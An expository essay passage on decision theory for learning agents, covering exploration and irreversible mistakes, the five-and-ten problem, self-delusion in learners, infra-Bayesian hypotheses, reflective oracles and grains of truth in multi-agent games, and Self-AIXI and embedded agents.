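Some acts are too dangerous to try even once. *Musings on Exploration* lists launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downwards when close to the ground and overwriting your own source code with random bits. If the world contains irreversible mistakes, an agent that explores for ever will eventually make one. The post therefore predicts that an agent able to modify itself will remove its exploration step. One commenter replied that simpler agents could do most of the exploring, since an agent with a brain of size 10^1000 could simulate one with a brain of size 10^999 and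 watch what happened to it. The post's author answered that the standard theory has agents explore for ever, so the larger agent would still explore too. Another commenter doubted that an agent would remove the exploration step if it could see that it needed the step to reason about its alternatives.

An agent can also learn the wrong answer from random acts, because an agent that takes the $10 at random differs from one that takes it on purpose. In another of Garrabrant's examples, the agent gets the amount it takes plus a much larger reward for being *predicted* to take the $5. The predictor has the same beliefs as the agent, so it can't predict when the agent will explore. Suppose the prediction reward is $100 times the predicted probability of taking the $5, and ε is 0.01.

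| The agent usually takes | Reward from the prediction | Total if it takes $5 today | Total if it takes $10 today |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $99 | $104 | $109 |
| $10 | $1 | $6 | $11 |

An agent that usually took the $5 would earn $104 on most days. But exploring lets it compare totals only within a row, and in both rows the $10 is better by $5, so the agent learns to take the $10 and ends up with $11. The same happens in a prisoner's dilemma against a player who tries to imitate the agent. The imitator can't foresee random defections, so those defections earn the agent more, and it learns to defect. The imitator then learns to expect defection. Slepnev similarly objected that, in Newcomb's problem, an agent that learns about rare acts from random trials ends up with a causal decision theorist's estimates.

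In a version of Troll Bridge for such learners, the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses because of its exploration step. If the agent has never crossed for any other reason, every crossing on record ended in an explosion, so it has no evidence that a deliberate crossing would be safe. *Musings on Exploration* considers the problem unfair, since a troll could target almost any method of trying things out. A person might fail too, if the troll could detect the thought that it would be fun to do something unusual. The post favors agents that explore only when they expect the information to be worth more than what they lose by exploring. It concedes that such an agent may start out nearly certain that any departure from one particular sequence of acts leads to hell. The agent then never departs from the sequence, so it never learns whether that belief is true, much like the agent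 that takes the $5 every day.

Garrabrant's second obstacle arises even if the predictor knows when the agent is exploring. Each day, the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss, which a powerful predictor can't see, and takes either $5 or $10. On heads, it also gets a large bonus, say $100, if the predictor expects that it would take the $5 on tails. Taking $10 on heads and $5 on tails then averages $57.50 a day, while always taking $10 averages $10. But on tails the prediction doesn't affect what the agent earns, and on heads the agent can no longer change what it would do on tails. So whatever it has seen, its data favour taking the $10. Garrabrant compares this to poker, and to people who refuse to say whether they know a secret even when they don't. An agent with an ordinary prior could go back to its beliefs from before the toss and choose a policy. Nobody knows how to do this with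 a logical inductor, whose beliefs don't come from updating a fixed prior.

### Mistaking your own pick for an expert's

A learner with plenty of data about an action can still misinterpret that action when it takes it itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. A learner has studied many games in which an expert who knew where the prize was opened the right box. It now has to play without being told where the prize is.

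As a spectator, the learner does well. If it sees an expert pick box 1, it correctly becomes certain that the prize is there. When it plays, it tries to act as an expert would, but it doesn't know where the prize is, so it gives each box a probability of ½ and picks one at random. Suppose it picks box 1. If it treats this pick like any other in its data, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{picks 1}) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12} = 1$$

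because an expert picks box 1 with probability 1 if the prize is there and probability 0 if it isn't. The learner has convinced itself of the prize's location by guessing. It would have been equally certain about box 2 if it had picked that. If it now finds a frog, its model can't cope, because it gave that combination of pick and frog a probability of zero.

Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion and suggest that something similar happens to language models, which generate a sentence and then read it as evidence. In their imagined example, an AI that takes orders for fast food says that cheeseburgers are on the menu, and from then on it has its own word for it. They recommend treating whatever the model generates as an intervention and whatever comes from outside as an observation. Under an intervention, the pick has the same probability *q* wherever the prize is, so

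$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{picks 1})) = \frac{q \times \tfrac12}{q \times \tfrac12 + q \times \tfrac12} = \tfrac12$$

The learner's probability stays at ½ until it opens the box. If it finds a frog, it correctly infers that the prize is in the other box.

Someone who thinks agents only learn which world they are in can reply that the second formula is ordinary conditioning too. The learner picked at random, so the correct probability of its pick is *q* wherever the prize is. Putting that into Bayes' rule gives ½ without any special operation for interventions. The learner went wrong because it falsely believed that it picks boxes the way an expert does.

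A learner could discover this mistake from data if its prior allowed for it. Suppose it gives probability 0.9 to "I pick like an expert" and 0.1 to "I pick at random". When it picks a box, it expects the prize with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. The first frog rules out the expert hypothesis, and from then on the learner expects the prize half the time. So the reply seems right about this example, though a learner that has only ever seen experts may not have the second hypothesis. Treating its picks as interventions avoids the mistake from the start, but as Ortega and colleagues point out, a learner can't evaluate an intervention without knowing what causes what. For example, if somebody put the prize in whichever box the learner picked, picking box 1 would settle where the prize is.

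The two methods give different answers when the learner's pick really is evidence about something it doesn't cause. Suppose an exact copy of the learner, using the same random numbers, picked a box earlier and put the prize in it. A learner with a correct self-model knows the prize is in whichever box it picks. One that treats its pick as an intervention doesn't update its beliefs about the past, so it expects to win half the time but wins every time. Newcomb's problem has this structure, so improving the learner's self-model doesn't resolve the disagreement between evidential and causal decision theory.

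### Hypotheses with a slot for the act

As a learner gets better at predicting itself, the probability it assigns to actions it doesn't take approaches zero. Control engineers avoid this by leaving the controller out of the model. As Ortega and colleagues explain, an action in control theory is an index that picks out one probability distribution from a family. It has no probability because it isn't a random variable.

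A hypothesis of this kind has a slot for the agent's act. An example for the program at the beginning is "an input of 0 gives 5, and an input of 1 gives 10". A hypothesis without a slot describes a whole world with the agent in it, for example "with probability 0.999 `agent` returns 0 and gets 5, and with probability 0.001 a fault makes it return 1 and it gets nothing". The observer's view treats what the agent does as one more fact about the world, so it requires hypotheses without a slot. A slot is more convenient for comparing options, because the hypothesis then predicts an outcome for every act, even unlikely ones.

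You can turn a hypothesis without a slot into one with a slot by conditioning on each act in turn, but this fails for acts with probability zero. Going the other way requires probabilities for the acts, which a hypothesis with a slot doesn't contain. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning that deals with both problems by allowing a hypothesis to be a set of probability distributions. To remove the slot, you include a distribution for each thing the agent might do. The set then represents complete uncertainty about the agent's choice, without assigning probabilities to the choices.

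To put the slot back, you score each act against every distribution in the set. For each distribution, you keep only the part in which the agent performs the act, without scaling it up as ordinary conditioning would, and count the part you removed as though it had the highest possible utility. The act's score is the lowest result across the set. In the following example, the highest possible utility is 20.

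| Distribution | Score for returning 0 | Score for returning 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9%: returns 0, gets 5; 0.1%: a fault makes it return 1, gets 0 | 0.999 × 5 + 0.001 × 20 = 5.015 | 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 × 20 = 19.98 |
| 99.9%: returns 1, gets 10; 0.1%: a fault makes it return 0, gets 0 | 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 × 20 = 19.98 | 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 20 = 10.01 |
| *Lowest* | *5.015* | *10.01* |

The program returns 1. If an act almost never happens in a distribution, its score under that distribution is close to 20, which is rarely the lowest. The act's final score comes from the distribution in which the act is normal. An evidential agent with only the first distribution would return 0, like the agent in the cosmic ray problem who takes the $1.

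The second distribution is essential. With the first alone, the program would still return 1, but only because it predicted that it wouldn't, in an extreme form of playing chicken. It would do the same if returning 1 launched the missiles. If, under the second distribution, returning 1 always came with a fault and earned nothing, the program would return 0, which is right if that distribution is accurate. So the method gives unlikely acts a definite score, but information about their consequences must still be supplied. Sometimes the description of each world must also include more than the agent's acts. In the transparent Newcomb problem, it must include the agent's whole policy.

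### Learners that have to predict one another

When several learners interact, each is part of what the others are trying to predict. Suppose two learners play a game repeatedly, each choosing the best strategy given what it expects the other to do. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that such players end up close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, provided their beliefs contain a grain of truth. Roughly, this means that each player initially assigns positive probability to the other's actual strategy. As data accumulate, that strategy comes to dominate the player's predictions.

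This condition is hard to meet. Suppose each player has a list of strategies the other might use. Player 1's best strategy, given its beliefs, may not be on player 2's list. Adding it changes what player 2 expects, which may change player 2's best strategy to one that isn't on player 1's list. If we add that one too, player 1's best strategy may change again. We need a list that already contains the best strategy for any player who expects the other's strategy to be on it.

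*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives Kalai and Lehrer's example of a small list of strategies that includes the best response to the strategies on it. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each strategy on the list cooperates until some fixed round and then defects forever, or starts defecting earlier if anybody else does. A player who expects one of these strategies does best to cooperate until shortly before the other player is likely to defect, which is also a strategy on the list. But these players never consider that somebody might forgive a defection.

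### Reflective oracles

If the list included every program, the players would face the infinite loop of simulations from the critic's game. The list would also include contrary programs, like the one in *FixDT* that does the opposite of what it predicts. A forecaster that always gives the same answer is wrong about such a program.

Benja Fallenstein and colleagues introduced reflective oracles in 2015 to get around this. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does program *T*, given input *x*, output *a* with probability greater than *p*?" The programs may themselves consult the oracle. For each program and input, there is a number *q* for every possible output, and these numbers add up to 1. The oracle answers

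$$\text{yes if } p < q_a, \qquad \text{no if } p > q_a, \qquad \text{either, at random, if } p = q_a$$

If the program always halts with an output, *q* is the true probability of that output. If it sometimes runs forever, the oracle divides the probability of running forever among the outputs.

A contrary program queries the oracle on whether it outputs *a* with probability greater than ½, and outputs *a* exactly when the answer is no. The oracle returns yes or no with equal probability, so the program outputs *a* with probability exactly ½, which is the one case where the oracle may answer at random.

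Wyeth and colleagues use this to build a list with a grain of truth. The list contains every strategy that a program can compute with the oracle, including every ordinary computable strategy. If a player spreads its belief over the whole list, a program with the oracle can compute the player's expectations. Another program can work out the best response to those expectations by querying the oracle about which of two acts is worth more, so the best response is also on the list. The players query the oracle instead of simulating each other.

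If the players know the game and see each other's moves, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem implies that their play comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, players who care mostly about the present round end up choosing heads about half the time. A player with beliefs about her opponent never needs to randomise, but these players do because the oracle can influence their beliefs enough to make heads and tails exactly equal in value.

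Wyeth and colleagues also prove a result for players who don't know what game they are in, or even that other players exist. These players use Thompson sampling. Each draws a hypothesis at random, weighted by the player's current credences, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. For each player, the probability that its strategy is nearly the best response to the others tends to 1. Players who maximised expected utility might never reach such a strategy, because they could decide that exploring was too dangerous.

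No real program has a reflective oracle. Some of these oracles are limit-computable, which means a program can produce a series of guesses that approach the right answers, but you never know how close a guess is. The players also have to share the same oracle, which is what makes their expectations of one another fit together. Wyeth and colleagues say it is hard to see how to justify this assumption for people, although they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

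### Agents that are uncertain about themselves

Some of this work builds on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans the sequence of actions with the highest expected reward. Its hypotheses take its actions as inputs, and AIXI is not part of the environments it considers.

Self-AIXI, a 2023 variant of AIXI, replaces planning with self-prediction. It has one model of its environment and another of its own behaviour. To evaluate an act, it supposes that it performs the act now and then does whatever its self-model predicts. It still treats the present act as an input, but it forecasts its later acts. In Wyeth and colleagues' version, the present act also counts as evidence about the later ones. A smoker who reasoned this way would consider the harm from today's cigarette together with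 the harm from those she is likely to smoke tomorrow if she smokes today. Wyeth and colleagues show that, with a reflective oracle, Self-AIXI's own policy is among those its self-model allows for. Earlier work suggests that Self-AIXI would eventually behave like AIXI, but they say the argument has gaps.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) removes the slot for the agent's action from the hypotheses. Its agents have beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent, its surroundings and any other agents. An agent predicts its actions and its observations with one model, and uses each as evidence about the other. It also reasons evidentially when it chooses. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, it cooperates because it takes its own cooperation as a sign that its copy will cooperate.

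The agents' prior gives more weight to simple universes. A universe with two similar programs takes less text to describe than one with two unrelated programs, because the description can reuse most of the first program for the second. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent with such a prior always starts out believing that its own policy and its environment are related. They consider this a principled reason to expect similar agents to act alike. The belief does follow from preferring simple hypotheses, but the agent holds it before meeting any opponent and still has to learn whether a particular opponent resembles it.

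Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium for these agents. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. In an embedded equilibrium, the policies are optimal given how similar the agents really are. If the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, their play converges to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium. It approaches an embedded equilibrium only under further conditions. To supply the grain of truth, they construct the Reflective Universal Inductor, an alternative to reflective oracles, and prove that it exists. It can predict universes containing agents that use the same inductor.

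The gap between the two kinds of equilibrium is another instance of the five-and-ten problem. A grain of truth guarantees that an agent's predictions become accurate about what happens, but not about what would follow from actions it never takes. Suppose two such agents cooperate in every round of a prisoner's dilemma because each believes that if it defected, the other would defect in the same round. Because neither ever defects, their predictions are correct every time, whether or not that belief is true.

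The agents could try to test the belief by occasionally defecting at random. These defections would go unmatched if the belief were false, but also if the two agents deliberate in the same way and only their random numbers differ. In the second case, the other agent would match a deliberate defection, but no number of random defections would reveal this.
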